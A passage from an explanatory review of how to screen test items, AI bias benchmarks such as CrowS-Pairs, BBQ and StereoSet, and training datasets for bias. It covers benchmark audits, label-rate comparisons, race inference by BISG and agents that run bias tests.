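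The 27% figure is also imprecise. Only 19% of the rejected items in the test data had a usable reason for rejection, mostly because developers had left no comment. That leaves roughly 340 items across nine categories, and items with a recorded reason may differ from those without one.

Finally, the category leaves out some of what a test maker would call bias. If trial data showed severe differential item functioning (DIF), the programme sent the item to experts for "data review", a separate category. In other work, Maeda and Lu have studied predicting DIF from item text.

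### Newer models as judges of items

Both studies used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their recall figures don't set a limit on what detectors can do. The closest tests of newer models concern the general quality of test questions, and their results are mixed.

In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used AI to write English test items for American schools. A commercial evaluator based on a language model passed 97.8% of the 9,074 items in their final run. The researchers then gave a sample of 390 items to three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, without revealing the evaluator's verdicts. They asked each model to look for wrong or incomplete answer keys, ambiguous questions, and items that did not fit the curriculum standard or grade.

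The models agreed only weakly with the evaluator. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.13 after an adjustment for how rarely items failed in the final run. The models did not agree much better with one another, with a kappa of 0.40 between Gemini and GPT-5.1 and about 0.1 between either of them and Qwen3-235B. On fill-in-the-blank items from the final run, Gemini accepted 67%, GPT-5.1 87% and Qwen 99%. A test maker using the same instructions would therefore get very different screening results depending on the model.

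Size alone did not make a model a good judge. Qwen3-235B has nearly 400 times as many parameters as the model that wrote the critiques for Maeda and Lu, yet it flagged only 8% of the items that the commercial evaluator had rejected. Gemini and GPT-5.1 were stricter and often gave the same reason for rejecting a fill-in-the-blank item, that its answer key left out acceptable answers. No human experts judged the sample, so it is unclear which model was most accurate.

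Chen and colleagues also tried to train a cheaper judge on about 40,000 of the evaluator's verdicts. Their first version passed almost everything and caught only 8% of the failing items. Giving it more examples of failures, and then the evaluator's reasoning, raised this to 63% but lowered precision from 56% to 15%. F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.25, but all of that gain came with the added failures. Adding the reasoning only raised recall and lowered precision, much as lowering a threshold does.

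Leniency was also a problem in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), which had two small models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate mathematics questions on 24 criteria. Some questions came from the official bank for the SAT, an American college admissions test, and the same two models had written the others. Between 74% and 93% of the ratings were five out of five, and both models gave the AI-written questions slightly higher average marks than the official ones. High marks may be right for the official questions, which experts had already vetted, but a judge that gives nearly everything full marks is of little use for finding the few bad items.

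Neither An nor Chen and colleagues gave these models any criteria specifically about bias. How well a model checks answer keys may not show how well it recognises stereotypes or regional references. A better test would give a current model the whole item, including any passage and pictures, along with the construct and the relevant codebook entries, and compare its flags with the judgements of trained reviewers. Stowe and colleagues gave GPT-4 neither the construct nor the questions that went with each text. Maeda and Lu gave their critique model the subject, grade and curriculum standard, but not the passage.

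## Screening the prompts used to test AI systems

A faulty prompt in a test of an AI system can mislead the tester by making a fair system look biased or a biased one look fair. Developers usually run such prompts in large sets called benchmarks and often produce them from templates, so one fault in a template can recur in many prompts.

### How a bias benchmark goes wrong

Many benchmarks use pairs of sentences that should differ only in the group they mention. CrowS-Pairs, from 2020, has 1,508 such pairs. The tester checks which sentence in each pair a language model assigns a higher probability. A score of 50 means that the stereotyped sentence had the higher probability in half the pairs. If the sentences in a pair differ in some other way, that difference may explain the result.

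While translating the set, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, found three kinds of faulty pair.

| Fault | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra change, same general meaning | A man is bad at "pretending" as women do / bad at "acting" as men do | 22 |
| Extra change that alters the meaning | "Women always get into situations" / "Men don't always get into situations" | 64 |
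| Two different kinds of group | Bob "was denied because he was poor" / "white" | 64 |

Sometimes the stereotype is unclear. The same researchers asked volunteers which kind of bias various sentences expressed, and the volunteers saw none in 18% of 2,599 judgements. One example was a sentence about a woman, Marie, who shrieks at a spider. It may allude to the idea that women fear spiders, or it may just describe Marie.

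Other benchmarks ask the model questions. The best known, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, 2022), describes two people and asks which of them did something. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a fact that supplies the answer. A model that keeps naming the stereotyped person in ambiguous versions is probably relying on the stereotype.

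The position of the correct answer also matters in multiple-choice questions. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last. Those models are old, but any model that favors one position would cause the same problem. If a model always picked the first option, it would get every ambiguous question right when "unknown" was always listed first and every one wrong when it was always listed last, and neither score would measure stereotyping.

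A model may also tend to pick a particular word whatever the question. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of BBQ, therefore pairs negative questions with non-negative ones, such as "Who failed?" and "Who passed?" A model that answers "the man" to the first and "the woman" to the second seems to associate men with failure. If it answers "the man" to both, it probably just tends to pick that word.

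### Audits of the stereotype benchmarks

The best-known audit is *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), by Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues. They examined four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and the similar StereoSet, and found that the share of tests free of every fault on their list ranged from 0% to 58%. Besides mismatched wording, the faults included sentences that merely state a fact about a group and sentences that express no meaningful stereotype.

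Later estimates vary with what the auditors looked for. The 150 faulty pairs in the table above make up about 10% of CrowS-Pairs, and correcting them made little difference to the scores of English models. But Névéol and colleagues counted faults that a translator could fix by changing a few words, and such changes won't help a pair whose stereotype makes no sense.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, checked a selection of StereoSet against six of the conceptual faults from the 2021 audit. They removed a sentence only if two annotators had independently found a fault in it. This seems to have removed 29% of the stand-alone sentences (leaving 237 of 336) and 42% of the sentences that followed a context (leaving 91 of 156). Removing every sentence that either annotator flagged would have dropped at least as many.

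Researchers still use these benchmarks. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) includes StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) compares StereoSet with CrowS-Pairs while acknowledging considerable noise in both. Anyone comparing published scores should check whether they come from the original or a repaired version of each benchmark.

### Checks that software can make

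The simplest check compares the two texts of a pair word by word. Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024), in *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary*, wrote a short script that flags any pair with more than one differing word. It flagged 275 English pairs, while the translators had noted an extra change in only 86. Part of the gap comes from the script's stricter definition, which also covers pairs in which a group's name is several words long. Two reviewers corrected 272 of the 275.

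The one-word rule suits English better than many other languages. In French, articles and adjectives change with the gender of the noun, and grammar prevented the reviewers from fixing 75 of 252 flagged French pairs. In *Qistas*, a protocol for testing how AI models treat different groups in Iraqi society, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tell writers to swap the whole phrase that has to agree, including verbs and pronouns. A checker for Arabic would have to allow for these longer swaps.

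Software can also count how often an answer appears in each position. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, expands each template into eight test items by combining two contexts, two questions and two orders of the answer options. In the table, "target" means the stereotyped person.

| Context | Question | Correct answer | Position in order 1 | Position in order 2 |
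|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Negative | Unknown | Second | Third |
| Ambiguous | Non-negative | Unknown | Second | Third |
| Disambiguated | Negative | Target | First | Second |
| Disambiguated | Non-negative | Other person | Third | First |

A program confirms that the correct answer comes first in two of the eight questions, second in three and third in three, which is as even as eight questions allow. However, "unknown" is never the first option, so a model that always chose the first option would name a person in every ambiguous question. A screener could not tell why from the overall count, and should therefore count positions separately for each type of question. The researchers also balance the positions when they run the models, which should deal with the problem here.

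Balancing the positions of the correct answers may make repeated runs unnecessary. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers through all four positions and found that some models avoided option D. Still, the average over the four versions was very close to the result of a single run on the original questions, whose positions were already roughly balanced.

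Some faults are in the files rather than the prompts. Software that calculates a bias score for BBQ has to find the stereotyped answer by matching a group's name to the label on an answer option. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, found four inconsistencies in the official files that break direct matching, such as "low SES" (socioeconomic status) in one field and "lowSES" in another. In the affected categories, 17 to 50% of items had no identifiable stereotyped answer, so a scorer that relied on direct matching would underestimate bias. Counting unmatched items reveals this fault but misses items matched to the wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues also checked some matches by eye.

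The Qistas software checks prompts for coverage. It rejects a template that names one group and has no counterpart, or an ambiguous question whose answer key is anything other than "cannot be determined". It only warns about less serious gaps, such as too few prompts at one level of sensitivity.

### Repairing one pair

In the pair about women and men who get into "situations", a word-by-word comparison finds that "Women" changes to "Men" and that the second sentence also contains "don't". The software flags the pair but can't determine whether the extra word matters. A reader can see that it does, because the first sentence makes a general claim about women and the second denies the same claim about men. A model might score the first sentence higher simply because it has no negation.

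The obvious repair is to delete "don't", which leaves "Men always get into situations". The pair now differs by one word and passes the check.

The pair is still poor because "get into situations" is vague. The French translators wrote "des situations pas possibles", roughly "impossible situations", which is clearer. An English editor might try "get into trouble", but would then need to check whether people believe this of women more than of men. If they don't, the editor should drop the pair, since rewording it won't make it measure a stereotype.

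A repair can also introduce a new fault. In another CrowS-Pairs item, Fred was upset at attending either "a wedding of two women" or "a wedding of a man and a woman". Fort and colleagues shortened these to "a lesbian wedding" and "a straight wedding", which differ by one word. But people rarely say "straight wedding", and it sounds less natural than the original wording, so a model may assign that sentence a lower probability whether or not it is biased against lesbians.

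### Questions for a reader who knows the culture

Software can confirm that two prompts match, but not that a stereotype exists in the country where the test will run. Gomes and colleagues reviewed BBQ's 343 templates for use in Bangladesh and kept 140, replacing American details in 64 of them. They removed all the templates on race and nationality, which rely on American racial categories and immigration. They also removed 20 of the 25 on religion, some of which concerned groups rarely found in Bangladesh, such as Mormons. They left out the templates on sexual orientation only because these would need separate validation led by the community, so the omission does not mean that the prejudice is absent.

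The researchers then wrote 466 new templates on subjects such as marital status, regional origin and mental health. Three Bangladeshi students judged each English template. They saw the ambiguous text, the negative question and the two groups, but not the intended answer. They chose the group they thought most people in Bangladesh would give as the answer, and rated how common the attitude was on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers kept a template if at least two students chose the intended group and the average rating was at least 1.5.

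This left 372 templates, or 80%. The choice of group removed nearly all of the others, and the rating removed only two. The students confirmed 68 of 71 templates about mental health but only 62 of 100 about age and political attitudes. For the latter, the researchers had documented the political background better than the stereotypes themselves.

The students' judgements seem to have some validity, since all four models tested were more biased on the templates the students had confirmed than on those they had rejected. University students may still miss stereotypes that are common elsewhere in the country. For the Spanish and Catalan versions of BBQ, *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) records the age, religion, region and education of the people who validated new templates, so readers can at least see which groups are missing.

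After validation, the researchers excluded another twelve templates, either because the question assumed something true only of the stereotyped person or because the answer that went against the stereotype was forced.

### The Qistas field test

The Qistas protocol has four kinds of prompt. The first asks a model for the same piece of writing about two groups, and the second asks an ambiguous question in the style of BBQ. The third tests whether the model refuses a request about one group but not another, and the fourth asks the model to describe an event to see whether it uses loaded terms.

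In October 2026, Alseelawi and Aljumaily published a review of their first 58 items, which came from 25 template groups. They had written the items to try out the review process before finishing their guides, so the results do not show how often finished benchmarks are faulty.

Alseelawi reviewed every group against a checklist. He accepted one, marked 24 for correction and rejected none. An AI research assistant gave a second reading after each verdict, but its objections did not change the verdicts.

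Aljumaily then reviewed the same groups without seeing those verdicts. His first round was unusable, partly because the review form had let him accept nine groups while marking checks as failed. Using a rebuilt form, he accepted four groups, marked 20 for correction and rejected one. He agreed with Alseelawi on 19 of the 25. Both men were reviewing their own project, so outside reviewers might have agreed less often.

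The table gives the main defects from Alseelawi's review. A group could have more than one.

| Defect | Groups |
|---|---|
| The version in Iraqi dialect was only a placeholder | 5 |
| Two "alternative" wordings were identical | 4 |
| The prompt named the quality the test was measuring | 3 |
| The request set no limit on the length of the answer | 3 |
| Refusal tests had placeholders for groups and a single theme | 3 |
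| The deciding fact was generic and contradicted the text around it | 3 |
| The test of loaded terms had no word list or no reference to a documented event | 2 |

Identical wordings, placeholders and missing word lists account for 22 of the 36 failed checks, and a program could find most of these once someone had programmed it to check for them. The placeholders had already caused the automated count to put dialect coverage at 20% when it was zero. The authors have since changed the software to detect them.

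Other defects required a human reader to find them. Three prompts included instructions to write with "the same depth and style", use balanced terms or present both sides, but the tester wanted to observe whether the model would do these things without being told. A model that treats groups unequally in normal use might treat them equally when instructed to. The writer of another template had asked about matters that one religious community publishes and another keeps private, so a shorter answer about the second would not have shown bias. Aljumaily also pointed out that "of no known tribal affiliation", meant as a neutral description, carries a stigma in Iraq.

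Edits or redesigns fixed ten of the 24 groups and partly fixed three, while the other eleven needed new writing. The researchers have since expanded the set to 201 items, and later reviews found subtler problems. For instance, the researchers dropped the stereotype label from a question about women and traffic violations because one stereotype portrays women as less skilled drivers and another portrays them as less reckless, so neither answer clearly follows a stereotype. They registered their hypotheses in advance but had not run the items on any model when they published, so it is still unknown how much the repairs change a model's scores.

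### Marking prompts as sensitive before a model answers

The checks so far assess whether a prompt is a sound test. *Bias Ahead* describes a way to predict which prompts are likely to get a poor answer before running them on any model. It calls a prompt sensitive if it could provoke strong emotions, discomfort or judgement, often because it concerns a subject such as religion, politics or identity.

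A prompt can be sensitive without being biased. The earlier question about why older workers are "so bad with computers" presupposes a stereotype. "Should companies pay to retrain older workers?" does not, but a model could easily introduce the same stereotype in its answer. The study's labels do not separate the two clearly. Its definition allows a sensitive prompt to be discriminatory, and its examples include requests for a racist novel and for free film downloads.

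The researchers collected 12,801 prompts. ChatGPT wrote about a quarter of them, and chatbot users wrote the rest. Two annotators labelled 2,710 prompts (21%) as sensitive, settling disagreements by discussion. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees to label each prompt as sensitive or not. Its inputs are counts of nouns, verbs, adjectives and sensitive keywords, a score for emotional tone, and a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning from BERT.

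In tests on held-out parts of the same collection, the classifier had an accuracy of 91% and a recall of 80%. But that 80% is the average of its recall on sensitive prompts and its recall on non-sensitive prompts. Given the accuracy and the sizes of the two classes, this implies that the classifier caught only about 60% of sensitive prompts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others.

It did worse on SQuARe, a set of questions drawn from South Korean news headlines, where it caught 51% of sensitive questions and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. Its precision was still 98% only because nearly all SQuARe questions are sensitive. If 21% were sensitive, as in the researchers' own collection, the same error rates would give a precision of about 35%. A classifier trained on SQuARe and tested on the researchers' collection flagged almost everything.

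The evidence that sensitive prompts lead to biased answers is weaker still. The researchers put 500 sensitive prompts to three small models, three times each, and judged whether the answers were accurate and suitably phrased. Results varied by subject. Qwen2-7B failed in all three attempts to answer 36 of 70 prompts about relationships adequately, but only four of 73 about religion and philosophy. However, an answer could be inadequate without being biased, for example if it was too cold or did not acknowledge that the subject was delicate. The study also reports no comparison with ordinary prompts, so it cannot show that models answer sensitive ones less well.

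Reviewers screening a benchmark could use such a classifier to help choose which prompts to read first, provided they also read a sample of the prompts it does not flag. They should not use it to decide which prompts to remove, because a test of bias needs prompts on sensitive subjects.

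## Checking who is in a dataset and how they are labelled

Many faults in a dataset show up only in the totals, like the shortage of forum comments about disabled people in the earlier example. Screeners therefore count first, and then read the records that the counts make them suspicious of. The steps are much the same for a table of job applications as for labelled comments or photographs:

1. Count the records for each group and for combinations of groups.
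2. Compare the counts with the population the data should represent.
3. Compare how often each group gets each label.
4. Look for missing values, and for columns that stand in for group membership.
5. Read a sample of the records.

### Counting groups

A screener first has to decide what to count. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, covers about 497,000 records, but each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so a candidate for thirty jobs would appear thirty times. In a photo dataset, a screener can count people or images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) counts both in a public collection of 400 million captioned images that developers use to train image models. About 42% of the people detected by the software were men and 35% were women. The gap was smaller among images that showed only men or only women.

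A dataset can include enough people from each group but too few from a combination of groups. A dataset of 1,000 employees could be half women and one fifth Black and still have only 20 Black women. But the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and five age bands make 70 combinations, or an average of about 14 people each in a dataset of 1,000. With 14 people, an observed label rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. It makes sense to count every combination but compare label rates only for the larger ones.

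Whether a count is too low depends on the population the data should represent. Kolawole (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Social Bias Detection in Healthcare Research Datasets*, found that 83.6% of the patients in SyntheticMass, a set of artificial health records, were White, and treated this as a substantial imbalance. That share would be substantially too high for data meant to represent the whole United States, but slightly low for data meant to represent Maine, where about nine in ten people are White.

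Developers sometimes deliberately over-represent a small group in a dataset. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a representative test set of 1,000 records has about ten of its members. That is too few to measure how well a system works for them, so the developers may include 200.

### Comparing label rates

Suppose each record has a yes-or-no label, such as "invited to interview". The positive-label rate is the share of a group's records labelled "yes". Two measures compare the rate in group B with the rate in group A:

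difference = rate in B − rate in A

ratio = rate in B / rate in A

Equal treatment in this narrow sense means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The same formulas work for a trained model's predictions, and *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports both measures for several models. In one mortgage dataset, the rates for two racial groups differed by 9 percentage points and the ratio was 0.90. In a diabetes dataset, the difference was 5 points and the ratio was 0.58. These figures imply rates of about 94% and 85% for the mortgage data, and 11% and 6% for the diabetes data. The mortgage disparity is therefore the larger of the two when measured by difference, but the smaller when measured by ratio.

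The ratio also depends on which label counts as positive. If a positive prediction in the mortgage data means approval, refusals are about 2.5 times as common in one group as in the other in the same figures. The difference is 9 points whichever label counts as positive. A screener should therefore report both measures along with the rates.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares ratios with a threshold of 0.80, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from American employment practice. A ratio below the threshold is a reason to investigate, but a dataset can meet it and still be unfair.

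### A gap that narrows

Kolawole also reports a difference of 0.82 between younger and elderly patients in the SyntheticMass data on healthcare costs. Older people generally need more care, so much of that gap could have a legitimate cause. To find out, a screener has to compare younger and elderly patients who need similar amounts of care.

The table shows an invented example. A company wants to train a CV-screening tool on 2,000 past applications for a bookkeeping job. The positive label is "invited to interview", and the legitimate factor is an accounting certificate.

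| | Group A invited | Group B invited | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 560 of 800 (70%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | −5 points | 0.93 |
| Without certificate | 40 of 200 (20%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | −5 points | 0.75 |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | −25 points | 0.58 |

Among people with the same certificate status, the gap is 5 points instead of 25. The other 20 points arise because 80% of group A has the certificate and only 40% of group B does. For a factor with more than two values, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the records into ten bands, computes the gap within each band, and averages the ten gaps, weighting each by the size of its band.

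The comparison shows how much of the gap is associated with the certificate, but not whether the job requires one or whether group B had the same chance to get one. The remaining 5 points could reflect prejudice or another legitimate factor, such as experience. They could also be partly chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. If the comparison had adjusted for a former manager's ratings instead of certificates, it would have hidden any prejudice that had also lowered those ratings.

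It can be hard to agree on which factors legitimately explain a gap between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their postcode. The premiums were all for the same car, credit quality and clean driving record. Black voters faced premiums about $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the gap to $2.55, and also adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment reduced it to $1.74. An insurer might call local poverty a fair predictor of claims, but a critic could reply that Black drivers live in poorer areas because of residential segregation, and the regression can't be used to tell which of them is right.

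The data needed for an adjustment often don't exist. The employment agency's dataset had no information on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so its auditors could not compare equally qualified people.

### Missing values, proxies and reading the records

Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, describe a completeness score, the number of values present in a record divided by the number there should be. A screener can average this score by group. If income is missing for 5% of group A and 30% of group B, a developer who deletes incomplete records, as is common, would remove almost a third of group B.

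A proxy is a column that reveals group membership indirectly, as a postcode can reveal race. To find proxies, a screener can train a simple model to predict the group from all the other columns. If the model does much better than chance, the columns it relies on most are the proxies. A proxy isn't necessarily a fault. The accounting certificate would count as a proxy by this test, because group A is twice as likely to have it, but the job may still require it.

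Developers often try to prevent discrimination by leaving a sensitive column, such as race or sex, out of the data. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) treats this as a basic requirement, and found that language models asked to write prediction software failed to do it in 88.3% of cases. But removing the column leaves its proxies, the other columns that correlate with it, and a screener can't find them without the original column to compare against. It is better to keep the column for checking, even if the finished model will never use it.

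The last step is to read some records. A random sample may miss small groups, so the screener should draw some records from every combination of group and label. Reading each record before seeing its label makes it harder to rationalise a bad label. A small sample can reveal common faults, but it can't rule out rare ones. A screener who reads 60 randomly chosen records from a group and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the group's records are faulty.

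Rass and Dallinger offer a way to find suspicious labels. An expert writes if-then rules before seeing the data, and a regression tests which rules help predict the labels. If two contradictory rules are both statistically significant, the labellers may have interpreted a criterion in different ways, or someone may have labelled the wrong row of a spreadsheet. The method also helps identify the records responsible. Consistent labels can still be skewed, as when most labellers of toxic comments misjudge the same dialect.

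### When nobody recorded the groups

All of these comparisons require the screener to know who belongs to which group. If the dataset doesn't include that information, the screener can ask people, infer each person's group, or use a proxy that applies to many people at once.

Asking people directly is usually the most accurate method, and Girrbach and colleagues recommend it for future image collections. But some people don't answer. Gender was missing from 24.0% of the employment agency's records and country of origin from 14.5%. If women made up 45% of the records with a known gender, their share of all the records could be from 34% to 58%, depending on the gender of the rest. Asking also creates a sensitive file that could leak, so the developer needs consent, secure storage and legal permission to hold it. Developers also can't ask the millions of strangers in photographs collected from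 the web.

Software can infer race from a person's name and address. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two sets of census figures:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. One neighbourhood contains 0.01% of all White people and 0.05% of all Black people. For a resident with that surname, the probability of being Black is 0.40 × 0.05 / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.01), or 77%. The method would label this person Black, but might well label a cousin with the same surname White if the cousin lived in a different neighbourhood.

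Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names by comparing its labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters.

| Self-reported group | Voters | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | – |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

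The researchers describe the method as relatively accurate for Black voters, at 73.9%. That figure is its precision, the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Its recall, the share of Black voters who were labelled Black, was only 65%, so a screener who used these labels to count groups would count too few Black voters and too many White ones.

Wrong labels also distort the gap between groups. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome, and there are only two groups, the gap shrinks in a predictable way:

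measured gap = true gap × (precision for A + precision for B − 1)

With a true gap of 20 points and precisions of 90% and 75%, the measured gap is 13 points. But labelling mistakes can be related to the outcome. In the insurance data, mislabelling unrelated to premiums would have reduced the gap between Black and White voters from $2.66 to about $1.71. When Xin and colleagues used the inferred labels, the gap instead rose to $3.42. A likely reason is that both the labelling method and the premiums depend on addresses. The method tends to label people Black in mostly Black areas, where premiums may be higher, and White in mostly White areas.

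*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites evidence that the accuracy of inferred race labels is only weakly related to the accuracy of the measured gap between groups, so better labels may not fix the measurement. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG mislabelled only 15.1% of Florida voters. It also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%. Where possible, a developer who infers race should ask a random sample of people in the dataset to report their own race, then check how much the measured gap changes when those answers are used.

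Inferring groups from photographs is also difficult because appearance is a poor guide to ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues had three AI models label a large sample of pictures, kept those on which all three agreed, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 87.4% accurate on test pictures, but these were also pictures on which the three models had agreed, so the test left out the hard cases. On 648 other pictures, the classifier's agreement with two human annotators had an average kappa of 0.638. The annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654. The classifier marked the ethnicity of more than half the people in the dataset as unclear, which may be the right answer for many of them.

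Inferring people's race or gender also intrudes on their privacy, since it labels them without their knowledge and sometimes wrongly. Someone could use the same classifier to profile people, so Girrbach and colleagues release it and the gender and ethnicity labels only to applicants who accept their terms.

A screener can use a proxy instead of labelling each person's group, for example by comparing label rates between postcodes where most people belong to group A and postcodes where most belong to group B. This adds no sensitive information to anyone's record, though a very small area could still identify someone. The comparison is cruder because both kinds of postcode contain a mix of groups. If each majority is 80%, a true gap of 20 percentage points between the groups appears as a gap of 12 between the postcodes, even when the areas are otherwise the same. Usually they also differ in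 other ways, such as schools or local jobs.

### Text and images without group labels

Web text has no fields recording people's gender or age. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), a planning guide from Google Research, suggests asking who is in such data, what content it has, and how the two are associated. For example, a team might count words for older people and mentions of medical topics, then check how often they appear together.

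The possible combinations are far too many to test, so the team starts with broad questions, such as whether people appear at all, and gives priority to age, gender and ethnicity. For each analysis, it notes the effort required, any word lists or classifiers used, and whether the result comes directly from the data or from a classifier's guess. For example, a count of the word "she" comes directly from the text, but a count of women in photographs includes any mistakes the classifier makes.

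The team then chooses an action. Díaz and colleagues illustrate this with two web datasets, a text collection called C4 and LAION-400M.

| Finding | Possible decisions |
|---|---|
| C4 has about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones | Add copies of texts with the pronouns swapped, or draw more text from balanced sources. If that costs too much, document the gap and test the model for it. |
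| Words for old age in C4 often occur with "dementia" and "frail" | Collect or generate more text about older people. Test the finished model and warn users if it has the same bias. |
| Words for gay, bisexual and transgender people in LAION-400M often accompany sexual images | Remove the sexual images, then rebalance. Or tag them, so that a model learns to recognise such content without producing it. |

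Whether to repair a dataset depends partly on what it is for. Retraining a large model is expensive, and researchers often can't predict how a change to its training data will affect it, so a warning and a test may be more sensible than rebalancing. Repairing a benchmark is easier to justify because people will use it many times.

Some of these decisions conflict. Removing sexual images could delete nearly half of the examples for some identity terms. Filtering out texts that use the word "frail" would similarly reduce the small amount of material on older people. Díaz and colleagues set no threshold for an acceptable gap, and their examples are only demonstrations. They didn't train models on the changed data, so it is unclear which action would have worked best.

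Girrbach and colleagues have since examined the same kind of association across nearly all of LAION-400M. Among images whose captions had a crime-related word, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the dataset overall. The share who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share who looked White was 22% lower. A caption with a crime word may concern a victim or a police officer, so someone should read a sample of the captions before calling every such pairing a stereotype. Combining gender with ethnicity showed that weapons and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men, but not with Middle Eastern women.

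Counts like these seem to matter for the finished model. The researchers took about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", and calculated what share of the matching single-gender images for each word showed women. In CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two families of image models trained on this or similar data, this share explained roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias across the words. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive, because too few of the images showed people who weren't White.

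### Agents that choose and run the tests

A screener has many statistical tests to choose from, and running them usually takes some programming. *BIASINSPECTOR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two language-model agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, that choose and run the tests for the user. A user uploads a table and asks a question such as "Does insurance type influence the allocation of medical resources?" The primary agent plans the analysis, prepares the data, runs the tests and writes a report with charts. An advisor agent criticises the plan and the results as the primary agent works. The agents have 46 ready-made tools, including 25 bias tests, and a library of 100 methods from published research. If a method has no ready-made tool, the primary agent writes the code for it.

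The researchers tested the system on 100 questions about five well-known datasets, covering income, crime, credit, health and education. The agents had to rate the bias in one or two columns on a five-level scale. For each question, five scripts also rated the bias, and the highest of their ratings became the reference answer. An agent's score was:

score = 1 − |agent's level − reference level| / 4

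The table gives average scores with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. "ReAct" is a general-purpose agent with the same tools, and the agent in the last column could do little more than read the data.

| Question | Two agents | One agent | ReAct | No bias tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance within a column | 84% | 86% | 73% | 60% |
| Link between columns | 73% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Type of bias not stated | 76% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
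| All questions | 78% | 77% | 68% | 61% |

The advisor improved results on links between columns but made them slightly worse elsewhere, so it raised the overall score by only one point. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the two agents together scored 72%.

The 78% that Li and colleagues call accuracy means that the agents were wrong by 0.9 of a level on average, not that they got 78% of the answers right. If the reference answers were spread evenly over the five levels, a program that always answered "3" would score 70%.

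The reference answers are also doubtful. No human expert set them, and because each is the highest of five ratings, one oversensitive script can determine the answer. Most of the tests for balance measure how evenly records are spread across categories or, for columns of numbers, features such as skewness and outliers. A column can score badly on either kind of test and still match the population it should represent. One method in the library rates a column as extremely biased if its most common value appears more than 100 times as often as its rarest. By that standard, the country-of-birth column in a representative American survey would be extremely biased.

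The toolbox also has gaps. Most of the tests use only one or two columns, so they can't adjust for the accounting certificate. One tool cleans up missing values before the analysis starts, but none is designed to compare missing values between groups.

Li and colleagues also had another model, o3-mini, score how well the agents worked, and compared its scores with those of human evaluators in 120 cases. The two sets of scores usually differed by about three to six points out of 100. But o3-mini scored tool use far too high for the agent that had almost no tools, and its score was 32 points above the human one when that agent ran on GPT-4o.

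*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later web application that does look at missing values by group. It suggests which columns in a table are sensitive and which one to predict, lets the user overrule it, and then trains a model to meet a chosen fairness target. On data about income and law students, it kept the difference in positive predictions between groups at 0.04 to 0.06, close to the target of 0.05. These experiments tested only how well the system reduced bias in predictions, so they don't show whether it would find a fault in a dataset.

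More recent evidence also suggests that such agents should not be left unattended. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) found that agents built less accurate and less fair prediction systems than experts did, and that their results varied widely from run to run. Asking the agents for fairer systems did not reliably help. Building a model is a different job from checking a dataset, but both require an agent to choose a suitable measure and write code that computes it correctly.

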